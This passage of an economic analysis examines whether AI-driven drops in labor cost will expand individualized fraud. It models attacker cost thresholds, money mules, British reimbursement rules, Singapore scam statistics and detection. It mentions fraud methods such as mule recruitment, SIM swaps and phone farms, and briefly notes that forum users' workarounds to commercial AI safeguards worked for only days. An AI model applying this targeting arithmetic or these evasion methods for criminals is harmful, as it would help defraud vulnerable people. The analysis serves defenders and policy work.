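4. The number of individualized attacks therefore stays capped, however cheap labor becomes.

The first premise is easy to accept for attacks meant to make money. According to *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (2020), an overview of the research, every criminal business process has logistical bottlenecks. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that thieves need money mules because US banks can reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. The argument's weak point is the step from the second premise to the conclusion, because a cost that recurs with every target doesn't by itself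 limit the number of targets.

### How far Herley's remark goes

The second premise comes from Herley, who remarked while looking for new defenses that an attack isn't scalable if any part of its cost grows linearly with the number of targets. One old proposal against spam was a small charge for every email. Another defense randomizes where a program's code and data are stored in memory, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. Both turn scalable attacks into non-scalable ones.

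The spam campaign earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message, or $35,000 in total, would have ended the business. The same charge would hardly affect a fraudster who writes personal emails to people worth $20 each on average, even though it would also make that attack non-scalable in Herley's sense.

Herley's condition describes how total cost grows, but whether someone is attacked depends on whether their value to the attacker exceeds a threshold. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and argues that if any attack were free, attackers would hit everybody continuously. A positive cost protects only people below the threshold.

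### Who makes the argument today

The closest present-day version of this argument is in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), by two fraud specialists at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. They propose a "Fraudster's Trilemma", in which organized attackers can't combine large scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out. Scripts and racks of phones are one-time costs that attackers can spread over many transactions, and fake accounts get cheaper in bulk. But each additional account for taking money out needs its own identity check or recruited mule, so the price per account doesn't fall with scale and may rise with demand. Criminals who buy and resell goods are instead limited by how many merchants sell things like gift cards and how many people buy them secondhand.

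Attackers can still grow under the trilemma by sending most of their money through a few accounts. He and Loh expect rational attackers to do this, and use the resulting concentration to detect them. Their main assumption, that cash-out accounts do not get cheaper as attackers need more of them, supports the second premise but not the conclusion. They say this assumption weakens where criminals can use cryptocurrency exchanges with lax controls or automate the resale of digital goods. They also study a different crime, in which one group controls thousands of fake accounts to abuse promotions or stolen cards, without having to win a victim's trust.

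In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas, researchers linked to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, analyzed discussions on underground forums up to mid-2026. They found little evidence that AI had disrupted cybercrime, and argue that coding was never what held criminals back. They see automating the "boring" logistical work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth. This supports the view that attackers have other bottlenecks. But if the barrier is boring work, part of it is labor, which AI might eventually do. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets if legitimate companies succeed in handing such work to AI agents. Their main advice, "don't panic", is about what criminals have done so far.

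They build on a framework in *Silicon den* by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, who treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and examine what stops each kind of crime from growing. The limit may be a bottleneck in the business or saturation, as when criminals compete for the same resources. This argument comes closer to establishing a real cap, but the cap has to be shown separately for each crime.

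Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for arguing that AI will spread slowly through the economy, explicitly exempt attackers from that argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt the technology. They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Their earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, places the best defenses against AI-written phishing in email filters, browsers and operating systems. So they believe that third parties can make attacks harder, which is a claim about policy and not a prediction that the number of individualized attacks will stay low.

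*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) is even more tentative. It raises the possibility that AI's savings in phishing are too small to matter beside other operational bottlenecks, but also that the tests don't reflect what attackers want. None of these researchers argues that the number of attacks will stay limited regardless of what AI does.

### What a cost floor does

The worked example shows how much the argument can establish. It assumes that there are a million savers, that the success rate is 1%, and that each victim loses half their savings.

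If $180 of the original $200 per target was labor, free labor lowers the cost to $20 and, as before, raises the number of people worth attacking from 3,950 to 125,000, a factor of 32. If only $100 was labor, the cost falls to $100, the threshold is $20,000, and about 11,200 people are worth attacking, less than three times the original number. Someone who accepts all three premises can therefore reasonably expect a small increase if the other costs are large.

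Neither floor caps the number of attacks. At $20 per target, attackers stop at 125,000 people because nobody else in this population has $4,000 in savings. In a population ten times as large, they would attack 1.25 million, and each attack would still cost $20. Attackers would also have more targets if they took all of a victim's savings instead of half. The threshold would fall to $2,000, and about 354,000 of the original million people would be worth attacking at the same $20 each.

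### Paying to try and paying to succeed

The effect of a cost also depends on when the attacker pays it. An attacker pays for phone numbers and computing on every attempt, including the 99 in 100 that fail. A mule or launderer typically takes a cut only of the money that arrives. On Complex Systems, McKenzie gives 10% as an example of a mule's cut.

Let a be the cost of each attempt, b a fixed cost that the attacker pays only on success, and m the share of the proceeds that goes to mules and launderers. With s the chance of success and f the share of the victim's savings taken, as before, the value threshold becomes

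v* = (a/s + b) / [(1 − m) × f].

Because the cost of each attempt is divided by the success rate, adding $1 per attempt raises the threshold 100 times as much as adding $1 per success. With no percentage fee, the increases are $200 and $2.

| What the attacker pays | Least savings worth attacking | People worth attacking |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per attempt, as before AI | $40,000 | 3,950 |
| $100 per attempt | $20,000 | 11,200 |
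| $20 per attempt | $4,000 | 125,000 |
| $20 per attempt and 10% of proceeds | $4,400 | 107,000 |
| $20 per attempt and 40% of proceeds | $6,700 | 58,000 |
| $20 per attempt and $500 per success | $5,000 | 89,000 |
| $520 per attempt | $104,000 | 940 |

If a launderer takes 40% of the stolen money, the pool of people worth attacking shrinks by more than half, but it is still about 15 times as large as it was before AI. A $500 cost shrinks the pool by less than a third if the attacker pays it only when an attack succeeds, but almost nobody is worth attacking if the attacker pays it on every attempt.

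A percentage fee alone doesn't make anyone too poor to attack. If attempts are free, an attacker who keeps 60% of a $50 theft still gains $30. A fixed cost per successful theft does set a minimum wealth for targets. If each theft uses up a $500 account, people with less than $1,000 are not worth attacking, even when attempts are free. Everyone in the example has at least $1,000, so this minimum protects none of them.

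An attacker may need an account ready before knowing whether the victim will pay, so an account that sits unused can add to the cost of failed attempts. Anyone who argues from the price of mules or accounts therefore has to show how many attempts each one serves.

### What a real cap would do

The conclusion follows only if attackers face a capacity limit or a cost that rises as they attack more people. Suppose an attacker in the worked example can complete only 100 cash-outs a month. If one attack in 100 succeeds, 10,000 attacks a month will produce all the successes the attacker can cash out. The attacker does best by choosing the 10,000 richest people, who each have more than about $21,500.

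This limit made no difference at the old cost of $200 per target, because only 3,950 people were worth attacking and they yielded about 40 payments. When labor is free and the other costs are $20 per target, the limit holds the first month's attacks to 10,000 instead of 125,000. Cutting that $20 to zero would add no attacks.

Under such a limit, cheap, capable labor would change who is attacked more than how many people are. More persuasive AI would even reduce the number attacked. If two attempts in 100 succeeded instead of one, 5,000 attacks would use up the month's cash-outs, and the attacker would concentrate on people with more than $34,200. The attacker would still have 100 victims, but they would be richer.

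Over a longer period, the protection depends on whether susceptibility is a fixed trait. If it is, the attacker has to move on to new people. The second month's targets have at least $13,600, and by the end of the year the attacker has reached people with $4,100, so the limit only delays the attacks on people of modest means. If susceptibility isn't fixed, the attacker can keep going back to the richest 10,000 and leave the others alone.

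A capacity limit also makes each additional cash-out valuable. The next person on the attacker's list has about $21,500, so a success would bring in almost $10,800. A success takes 100 attempts on average, which cost $2,000, so the attacker would pay up to about $8,800 for one more cash-out. Somebody may well offer one at that price. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, found that cash-out services had more listings and revenue than any other criminal service on sale. But it also found that criminals had few options for outsourcing and often traded in modest volumes, so the supply had limits.

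If attackers can pay for more cash-out capacity, they face a rising cost instead of a fixed ceiling. Suppose the first cash-out of a month costs the attacker $20, the second $40 and the hundredth $2,000. At $200 per attempt, the attacker makes about 3,700 attacks a month. At $20 per attempt, the number rises to about 22,000, which is six times as many instead of 32 times. Even if attempts are free, the number rises only to about 27,500, because the last cash-outs then cost as much as they bring in. A rising cost like this limits volume in a way that no constant cost can. But the limit can loosen over time, since high prices give people a reason to become launderers.

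Falling returns have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues report that some forum users said potential romance-fraud victims had grown warier of automated conversations or had turned to chatbots for company. Some therefore recommended fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices. If that pattern is general, launching many cheap attacks lowers the success rate of all of them. Some of the same users, though, saw an opening for more carefully tailored scams.

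A shortage of starting cash is a much weaker limit. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog where *Silicon den* was announced, compares cybercriminals' finances to those of an ice-cream stall, because they have no outside investors and must fund their growth from profits. At $20 each, attacking all 125,000 people costs $2.5 million. But an attacker in the example could begin with the 1,000 richest people for $20,000, expect ten victims, and take about $1.5 million from them. That money would pay for about 75,000 more attacks, whose proceeds would easily cover everyone left, so a lack of cash would limit only the first two rounds.

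### Whether the other costs will stay where they are

Much of what attackers buy is other people's labor, although the third premise treats labor and other costs as separate. A launderer's fee covers hours of work as well as the risk of prison and the scarcity of good accounts. Coda Story notes that money laundering is laborious and that gangs will want to cut back-office costs as much as banks do. If AI does the paperwork, competition could lead launderers to pass some of the saving on to their customers.

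Recruiting a mule also takes persuasion. McKenzie describes criminals who go back to someone they have already defrauded, pose as the agent investigating the case, and offer a work-from-home job passing on stolen money. Goregaokar adds that attackers may compromise people with little worth stealing just to use their verified bank accounts. The skills that make AI useful against victims could thus increase the supply of accounts. Banks could still close those accounts, so cheaper recruitment might only produce more mules whose accounts are soon closed.

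Fraudsters are also looking for ways to use AI to get past identity checks. Hughes and colleagues found forum users discussing the use of faked images and video to get accounts verified, and romance fraudsters commonly discussed using AI to evade checks on social media sites. They found almost no discussion of AI agents for cashing out and no market for such a service, which they would have expected to see by now if the tools worked well. But they studied open forums, and better-organized groups may keep their methods private.

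Automation can also raise spending on things other than labor. Since January 2026, the same researchers have seen much more talk of phone farms (collections of real phones controlled by one operator) and of services that route traffic through home internet connections. Criminals use both to get around platforms' restrictions on devices. If a $50 phone can be used on 50 targets before the platform bans it, it adds $1 to the cost of each attempt and raises the value threshold in the worked example by $200.

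AI companies' safeguards also add work for attackers. Forum users complained that after late 2024, methods for getting around the restrictions on commercial models usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues think this adds enough friction to hold back large-scale use. But finding a new method each week takes about the same effort whether the attacker has 100 targets or 100,000, so it is mainly a burden for small operators, who have fewer targets to spread it over.

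The best reply on behalf of the third premise is that banks, platforms and telephone companies don't have to leave the other costs where they are. In the worked example, they could push the number of people worth attacking back from 125,000 to 3,950 in any of these ways:

- adding $180 to the cost of each attempt;
- adding $18,000 to the cost of each success;
- making cash-out so difficult that launderers take 90% of the proceeds;
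- stopping nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

Making attackers pay $180 per attempt would be hard without also burdening honest customers, who open accounts and send messages too. Blocking more attacks is probably the most realistic option, because an email filter or a bank's fraud team can do it without charging anyone. It would also leave the attacker with about four victims instead of 40.

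Targets control some of the defenses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered attackers who already have administrator access to a network and are trying to install ransomware. The experts started from an 80% chance of success without AI, and thought the remaining failures came mainly from defenses such as offline backups, which AI can't overcome. Even perfect AI could raise the chance of success only to 100%, which would lower the value threshold by a fifth.

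That protection depends on the quality of the backups. Kapoor and Narayanan, who put most of their hopes in such defenses, warn that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended today, and that improving this will take investment and planning. Attackers whose labor costs have fallen can act before those improvements are made.

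## Payments, money mules and other intermediaries

A thief who has a victim's password or trust still has to move the money where the bank can't recover it. How much this protects people depends on whether cashing out has a constant fee, costs more as demand rises, or is limited by a fixed capacity.

### Why a stolen password needs a mule

The best-known argument for a limit concerns bank passwords. In the United States, Regulation E caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer at $50 if they report it promptly, and most banks waive even that. Florêncio and Herley point out that this guarantee would ruin banks if a password were enough to make an untraceable, irreversible transfer. Any customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect the money again from the bank. Since banks offer the guarantee and stay in business, they must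 be able to undo most such transfers. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organizations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million at stake.

Thieves get around this with money mules, who often believe they have found a job they can do from home. In one example:

1. The thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to the mule's account. The bank can still reverse this transfer.
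2. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad, showing identification and signing for it. Nobody can reverse this one.
3. The victim complains. The bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

The thief ends up $8,100 richer and the mule $8,100 poorer. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

Mules don't last long, because one complaint can expose the account. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most got a single transfer. Passwords were far easier to get. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 bank logins in ten days, and at that rate its operators would have needed about 300,000 single-use mules a year to use every login. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules*, conclude that a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud at all, because thieves already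 have more passwords than they can use. Thieves also have to limit how much they send a mule at once, since a large transfer may alert the bank or tempt the mule to keep the money.

Prices seem to confirm the shortage. Sellers offered stolen logins for 5% or less of the money in the account, which implies that whoever could empty it kept the rest. If individualized attacks carried a similar cash-out fee of 95%, the value threshold in the worked example at $20 per attempt would rise to $80,000. About 1,400 people would then be worth attacking, compared with 107,000 at a fee of 10%.

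But the 95% figure is poorly supported. Florêncio and Herley warn that the prices behind it were asking prices from anonymous sellers, and that no published account had observed a sale. In an earlier paper, they attributed the same low prices to the number of cheats in these markets. The mule's 10% is also weak evidence of scarcity, since a mule who understood the job would be unlikely to do it for $900. Kunal Mehta, who laundered money for the Washington bitcoin thieves, presumably understood the job and also charged 10%. Laundering does not seem to have been scarce, at least for customers with millions in cryptocurrency.

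### The banks behind spam

Spammers depended on banks in a different way, because many of them sold goods and took payment by card. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from the email to the delivery. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and picked out the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then placed over 100 orders and learned which bank had taken the payment for 76 of them.

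Thirteen banks processed the 76 payments, but some of them served shops that hardly advertised. Weighted by spam volume, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. A spammer who lost a domain name could buy another for under a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange.

Unlike a mule's account, a merchant account takes payments from thousands of customers. It is a setup cost that adds little to each further sale beyond the processor's fees. The study therefore shows that a defender can stop a great many sales by closing one account, not that each additional victim is expensive.

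Brand owners soon tried this by buying something from a spammer's shop, finding out which account took the money, and complaining to Visa or MasterCard. The card network then warned the bank, which faced escalating fines if it did nothing (Krebs on Security, 2012). In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs over two years and found that an account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

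The results differed by trade. In late 2011, a large software company pursued every program that sold counterfeit software, and every new account these programs opened. Card sales collapsed, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs had closed, though two had survived by dropping that company's products. Online pharmacies faced less systematic pressure. Of 32 pharmacy accounts that drew complaints, 25 were replaced by an account at another bank, and the researchers were unable to buy anything afterwards in only four cases. That is 13%, compared with 18% for pharmacy accounts that disappeared without a complaint, so complaints did not visibly drive pharmacies out of business. Complaints did raise their costs, because a bank that closes an account may keep the money it holds back against refunds, sometimes over $1 million.

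Sellers also learned to protect their accounts. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that filter out investigators' test purchases and share blacklists of suspicious customers. Some businesses kept finding banks. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that six banks on four continents flagged the company MOBE for hundreds of allegedly fraudulent transactions, and that the card networks kept handling its payments.

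Test purchases are harder to use for tracing the accounts behind individualized fraud. Anyone can buy from a spammer's shop, but a romance fraudster gives account details only to somebody who seems ready to pay, perhaps after weeks of conversation. An investigator would have to play the victim until then. LLMs could reduce this labor, as they could for fraudsters, and so help banks find the fraudsters' accounts.

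### When the victim makes the payment

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to thefts from the bank accounts of American consumers. In romance and investment fraud, the victim makes the payment, so nobody steals a password. Fintech News Singapore reports that victims transfer the money themselves in nearly four in five scam cases in Singapore.

Regulation E covers unauthorized transfers, so it generally doesn't help a person who chose to pay, and the bank has less reason to keep that payment reversible. A password thief needs a mule to wire the stolen money abroad or buy cryptocurrency with it, but a fraudster can get the victim to do this directly.

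A fraudster who asks for an ordinary domestic transfer still needs an account to receive it, but that account may stay usable for longer. People notice an emptied bank account within weeks, while an investment fraud may take as long as 18 months on average to come to light, according to claims-firm data cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Until then, the victim has no reason to complain and may keep paying. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, says that romance fraud victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realize what is happening.

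British figures suggest that single-use mules are no longer the rule, if they ever were. Victims made about 35,000 scam payments a month through the main instant payment system in the year after October 2024, so criminals would have needed about 420,000 accounts if each took only one payment. The fraud-prevention service Cifas recorded over 22,000 mule cases and over 63,000 cases of identity fraud involving bank accounts in 2025 (*Fraudscape 2026*, 2026). Even if criminals had used all 85,000 of these accounts, each would have taken about five payments on average. Either accounts survive several payments or banks fail to detect most of the accounts, and probably both are true. Some of the payments also went to cryptocurrency exchanges, where a fraudster may not need a mule.

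There is also little sign that the supply of mules is fixed. Mule cases rose 69% to over 13,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes part of this increase to better detection and a new category for recording such cases, so it can't show how fast recruitment is growing. But 57% of the cases involved people under 30, and recruiters find them through fake jobs and social media. This kind of supply can grow when someone puts more effort and money into recruiting.

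Fraudsters can also avoid bank accounts. A victim can be told to buy a gift card and read out the code, which the fraudster then resells at a discount. If the code sells for 70% of the card's value, the discount works like a 30% laundering fee. Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose price follows a currency such as the dollar, remove the risk that the proceeds lose value before the fraudster sells them. But some issuers can freeze their coins, and somebody still has to exchange them for ordinary money.

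Specialized markets now sell this service. Florêncio and Herley thought that criminals would struggle to specialize because no court enforces their contracts. "Guarantee marketplaces", mainly on the messaging app Telegram, offer a substitute for that enforcement by holding the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Elliptic (2025), a company that traces cryptocurrency, announced in June 2025 that the two largest had shut down. Like the spammers' banks, such markets give defenders a few large targets. But the closures won't limit fraud for long if launderers can find their customers again elsewhere, and a new Telegram channel is easier to open than a merchant account.

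### Making British banks pay

If banks guard against irreversible transfers because they bear the losses, making them liable for payments that victims authorize should have a similar effect. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and payment firms to reimburse most victims of such fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Seers reported for Reuters that no other country requires this. The receiving firm's half matters most here, because a bank that held a mule's account previously had little to lose.

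Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the regulator, estimates that losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Rates of incoming fraud fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where they had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where they had been lowest. This pattern is consistent with liability changing the firms' behavior, but very high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway, and there was no comparison group because the rule covered the whole market at once.

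The banks' own figures seem to contradict this, mostly because they date frauds differently. Payment Expert (2026), using UK Finance's data, reported that losses from payments that victims authorized rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while unauthorized losses fell 5%. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes investment frauds from before the rule. Frontier counts frauds by the date of payment, and only if victims reported them within six months. This makes the years comparable but leaves out many of the slow frauds that depend most on conversation.

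Frontier considers it plausible that slow frauds fell as much as quick ones, because they are larger and banks have at least as much reason to prevent them. If so, the reduction is £91 million. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Losses from impersonation scams and fake invoices fell to record lows in 2025, but losses from investment and romance scams were the highest on record. Some of these payments predate the rule, so the figures don't show that it failed. But a bank can more easily interrupt a victim who has just had a frightening phone call than one who has trusted the fraudster for months. The evidence that the rule reduced quick scams is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced long, personal ones.

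Reimbursing a victim takes nothing from the thief, who keeps the money unless a bank recovers it. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The rule reduces fraud only by giving firms a reason to stop fraudulent payments. Firms responded by monitoring more closely, warning customers, and in some cases holding suspicious payments while staff check them. Frontier estimates the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, or 60 to 77 pence for each pound of fraud prevented.

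Fraudsters also had ways around the rule, which does not cover payments to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, losses through foreign accounts rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier can't say how much of these increases the rule caused. Fraud through exchanges was already growing, and Frontier's estimate of the overall fall includes much of it.

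Even taken at face value, a fall of a fifth is small compared with the growth that free labor could cause. In the worked example at $20 per attempt, about 88,000 people would still be worth attacking if banks stopped 21% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That is 22 times as many as before AI.

### Fewer scams in Singapore

Singapore is the clearest example of a country where recorded scams fell while AI was spreading. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports the first full-year drop, and Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports that scam and cybercrime cases fell 17.9% in the following half-year.

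| Period | Scam cases | Losses (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,112 million |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 913 million |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | 500 million |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | 411 million |

The fall in losses is less impressive than it looks. Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) attributes S$237.9 million of the 2024 total to four cases. That is more than the whole decline in 2025. The police also revise their figures as they reclassify cases. They raised their figure for losses in the first half of 2024 from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). If they revise the total for early 2026 up by the same proportion, it will reach S$556 million, and the latest decline will disappear. If they revise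 it up by as much as they did the total for early 2025, it will reach S$450 million, still a tenth below the year before.

The number of cases is better evidence, because a few very large thefts can't distort it. It fell by 28% in 2025 and by another 14% in the first half of 2026. But the median loss rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), and the number of people who lost more than S$100,000 in the first half of the year rose from around 700 to around 1,000. The model predicts fewer victims and larger losses when each success becomes more expensive, because attackers give up on poorer people first. The same pattern would appear if police had become better at stopping small scams.

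Several measures could have contributed. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that in six months police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines, investigated over 2,900 mules and scammers, and charged at least 470. Some of those convicted were sentenced to caning as well as prison. Since July 2025, police have also been able to order blocks on transfers by someone about to pay a scammer, but they had issued only two such orders by 21 August, so this power is unlikely to explain most of that year's fall. Text messages to likely victims reached far more people, over 14,200 in the first half of 2025.

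Cryptocurrency does not seem to have cancelled out these gains. Its share of scam losses rose from 6.8% in 2023 to almost 25% in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024* (2025). The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that the share fell to about 20% in 2025. If scammers had responded to tighter bank controls by moving to cryptocurrency, the share should have kept rising.

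### Phone lines, profiles and identity checks

Singapore's police disrupted about 2.8 mobile lines for every reported scam in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough idea of what attackers spend on phone lines. Assuming a line costs $10, attackers lost $28 worth of lines per successful scam, which would raise the value threshold in the worked example by only $56. Disrupting lines probably helps more by cutting off conversations before the victim pays than by making phone numbers expensive.

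Identity documents can cost much more. Scam industry insiders have quoted $70 to $100 for documents used to open social media profiles. The added cost per target depends on how long a profile survives. At $100, a profile used on only one target raises the threshold in the worked example by $20,000, while one used on 30 targets raises it by less than $700. Platforms can therefore do more to protect people of modest means by removing fake profiles quickly than by making new ones slightly more expensive to open.

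Attackers can also take over accounts that have already passed identity checks. In an unauthorized SIM swap, a criminal gets a telephone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and then receives the login codes meant for the victim. Cifas recorded five times as many of these swaps in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Takeovers of online shopping accounts rose by 84%. A stolen account comes with a real person's name and history, so stricter identity checks for new customers do little to stop its use.

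### AI for recruiting mules and for finding them

Cifas says common lures for mules include job scams, "business opportunities" and deliberate overpayments to people selling things online. An LLM could write to thousands of candidates using any of these lures, but no one knows how many mules criminals have recruited with LLMs.

The evidence on identity checks is a little better. Cifas reports that criminals use AI to produce fake documents quickly and in large numbers. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that fraudsters use deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice, when opening accounts. Both companies sell fraud detection, so they benefit if the threat looks serious. Identity fraud involving bank accounts rose by 10% in Britain in 2025, while identity fraud as a whole fell by 3%. Either better fakes or a larger supply of stolen personal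 data could explain the rise.

Some evidence suggests that banks' use of AI reduces losses. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that the reimbursement rule had led it to introduce new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were around half of what it had forecast. Because the firm made the forecast itself and introduced all these changes together, it is unclear how much the models contributed.

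The number of payments criminals can receive equals the number of accounts they control times the number of payments each account takes before a bank freezes it. The two uses of AI affect different factors in this calculation. With 1,000 accounts that take five payments each, criminals can receive 5,000 payments. If AI doubles the number of accounts and banks halve the number of payments each one takes, the total stays at 5,000.

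Banks have an advantage over criminals who open accounts with fake documents, because every later payment gives the bank another chance to catch the account. However good the document, a mule's account takes in money from strangers and quickly sends it on. Florêncio and Herley noted that a bank can check such an account by asking the banks that sent the money whether the transfers look suspicious. This requires cooperation, and firms told Frontier that attempts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled. Smaller firms doubted that sharing would repay its cost, and the data are of little use until most firms take part.

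## Detection when many targets are attacked at once

Any person an attacker approaches might expose the whole operation. Herley counts this risk among the severe constraints on scalable attacks. A campaign that reaches millions of people is almost certain to be noticed, and it alerts rival criminals as well as defenders. Someone who attacks ten people a month runs less risk of exposure, because targets in different towns are unlikely to talk to each other.

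An AI system that runs thousands of individualized attacks approaches as many people as a small phishing campaign does, but each person sees something different.

### How long an operation lasts

Suppose each target has a 1% chance of exposing the operation. For example, half of the targets might realize what is going on, a tenth of those might tell somebody who can act on it, and one in five of those reports might contain a clue that leads to the rest. If the targets act independently, the chance of reaching n of them unexposed is

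0.99^n.

That puts the chance of avoiding exposure at 37% for 100 targets, 5% for 300, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. If a single exposure permanently ended an operation, few operations would get beyond a few hundred targets, however cheap their labor was.

An attacker who is exposed can usually start again, and may lose only one identity, meaning a phone number, a profile, an email domain and anything else tied to them. If an identity costs $500 and lasts for 100 targets on average, exposure adds $5 to the cost of each target. In the worked example at $20 per attempt, this raises the value threshold from $4,000 to $5,000 and cuts the number of people worth attacking from 125,000 to 89,000.

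The cost rises if defenders can get from one identity to others. If each target has a chance p of causing an exposure, each exposure destroys k identities, and each identity costs R to replace, exposure adds

p × k × R

to the cost of each target. With p at 1% and R at $500:

| Identities lost per exposure | Average targets per identity | Added cost per target | People worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
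| 1 | 100 | $5 | 89,000 |
| 5 | 20 | $25 | 37,000 |
| 20 | 5 | $100 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 1 | $500 | 940 |

In the last row, fewer people are worth attacking than the 3,950 who were before AI. The protection that detection gives people of modest means therefore depends largely on how well defenders can link one attack to another.

Cheaper labor also means that an attacker loses less when exposed. A romance fraudster who loses a profile may lose 30 half-finished conversations with it. By the earlier estimates, those conversations cost about $2,600 if a person paid $5.47 an hour wrote them, but at most $180 in computing at late 2026 prices if an AI did.

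The arithmetic also assumes that exposure takes effect at once. Software can approach 1,000 people on the same day, and if a report takes a week to lead to action, it can't stop an attack that was over in a day. Exposure is a greater danger to frauds that take months, because the first target to become suspicious may complain while the other conversations are still going on.

### Filters and messages that all differ

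When thousands of people receive the same email, a filter can use a few complaints to block the remaining copies. This doesn't work when each email is written for one person, because there are no copies to match. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that even when models wrote several emails to the same person, any two shared only 20% to 23% of their vocabulary.

Ordinary filters do badly against such emails. When Czybik and colleagues tested the German university's spam filter on their emails, it flagged one of 3,949. It did no better on emails written by people, so it seems to struggle with plausible one-off messages in general.

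Specialized detectors have done much better in the laboratory. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes one that was trained only on older phishing and harmless emails. On 333 personalized phishing emails written by LLMs, it scored 91% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Another detector identified 98.96% of LLM-written phishing emails.

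These figures are a poor guide to detection in a real inbox, where personal attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 is a personal attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. Attackers have the same difficulty when they look for rare victims. Defenders also can't block every email that reads like an LLM wrote it, because many honest people now use LLMs to write emails.

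A filter can also examine where a message came from and how the sender behaves. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign from August 2025 whose senders had apparently used AI to disguise its malicious contents. Microsoft blocked it using signals from the campaign's infrastructure, behavior and context. The company says that using AI leaves these signals largely unchanged and often introduces new traces. But Microsoft sells the filter, and we can't tell from one blocked campaign how many others it missed.

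### What separate attacks have in common

The German emails differed in their text but came from a limited set of invented senders. Czybik and colleagues say the senders' names would have been enough to filter out the campaign once somebody noticed the pattern. They assumed an attacker would also reuse domains, to avoid registering too many.

Some of this sharing saves little money. At the price Heiding and colleagues assumed, a separate domain for every target would cost about $1 per target, which would raise the value threshold in the worked example by only $200. Phones and verified accounts are harder to get in large numbers.

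*Victim as a Service* describes Chatterbox, a defensive system in which LLMs play 37 invented people and talk to fraudsters. Each person had separate social media accounts, but phones and SIM cards were too expensive and awkward to manage for everyone to have one, so the 37 shared eight WhatsApp accounts, grouped by first name. A fraudster who dealt with two people of the same name could have discovered the connection, so the system had to abandon the second conversation when this was about to happen. Criminals who run thousands of identities have the same reason to share accounts, which exposes them to detection in the same way.

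Payments can connect victims whom the attacker approached in different ways. *Victim as a Service* cites a study that started from cryptocurrency wallets known to belong to romance-baiting operations, grouped them with related wallets, and estimated losses of $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. Rewriting the messages does not hide these connections. But investigators can trace a payment only after somebody has made it, so this evidence protects only later victims.

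### Monitoring by AI companies

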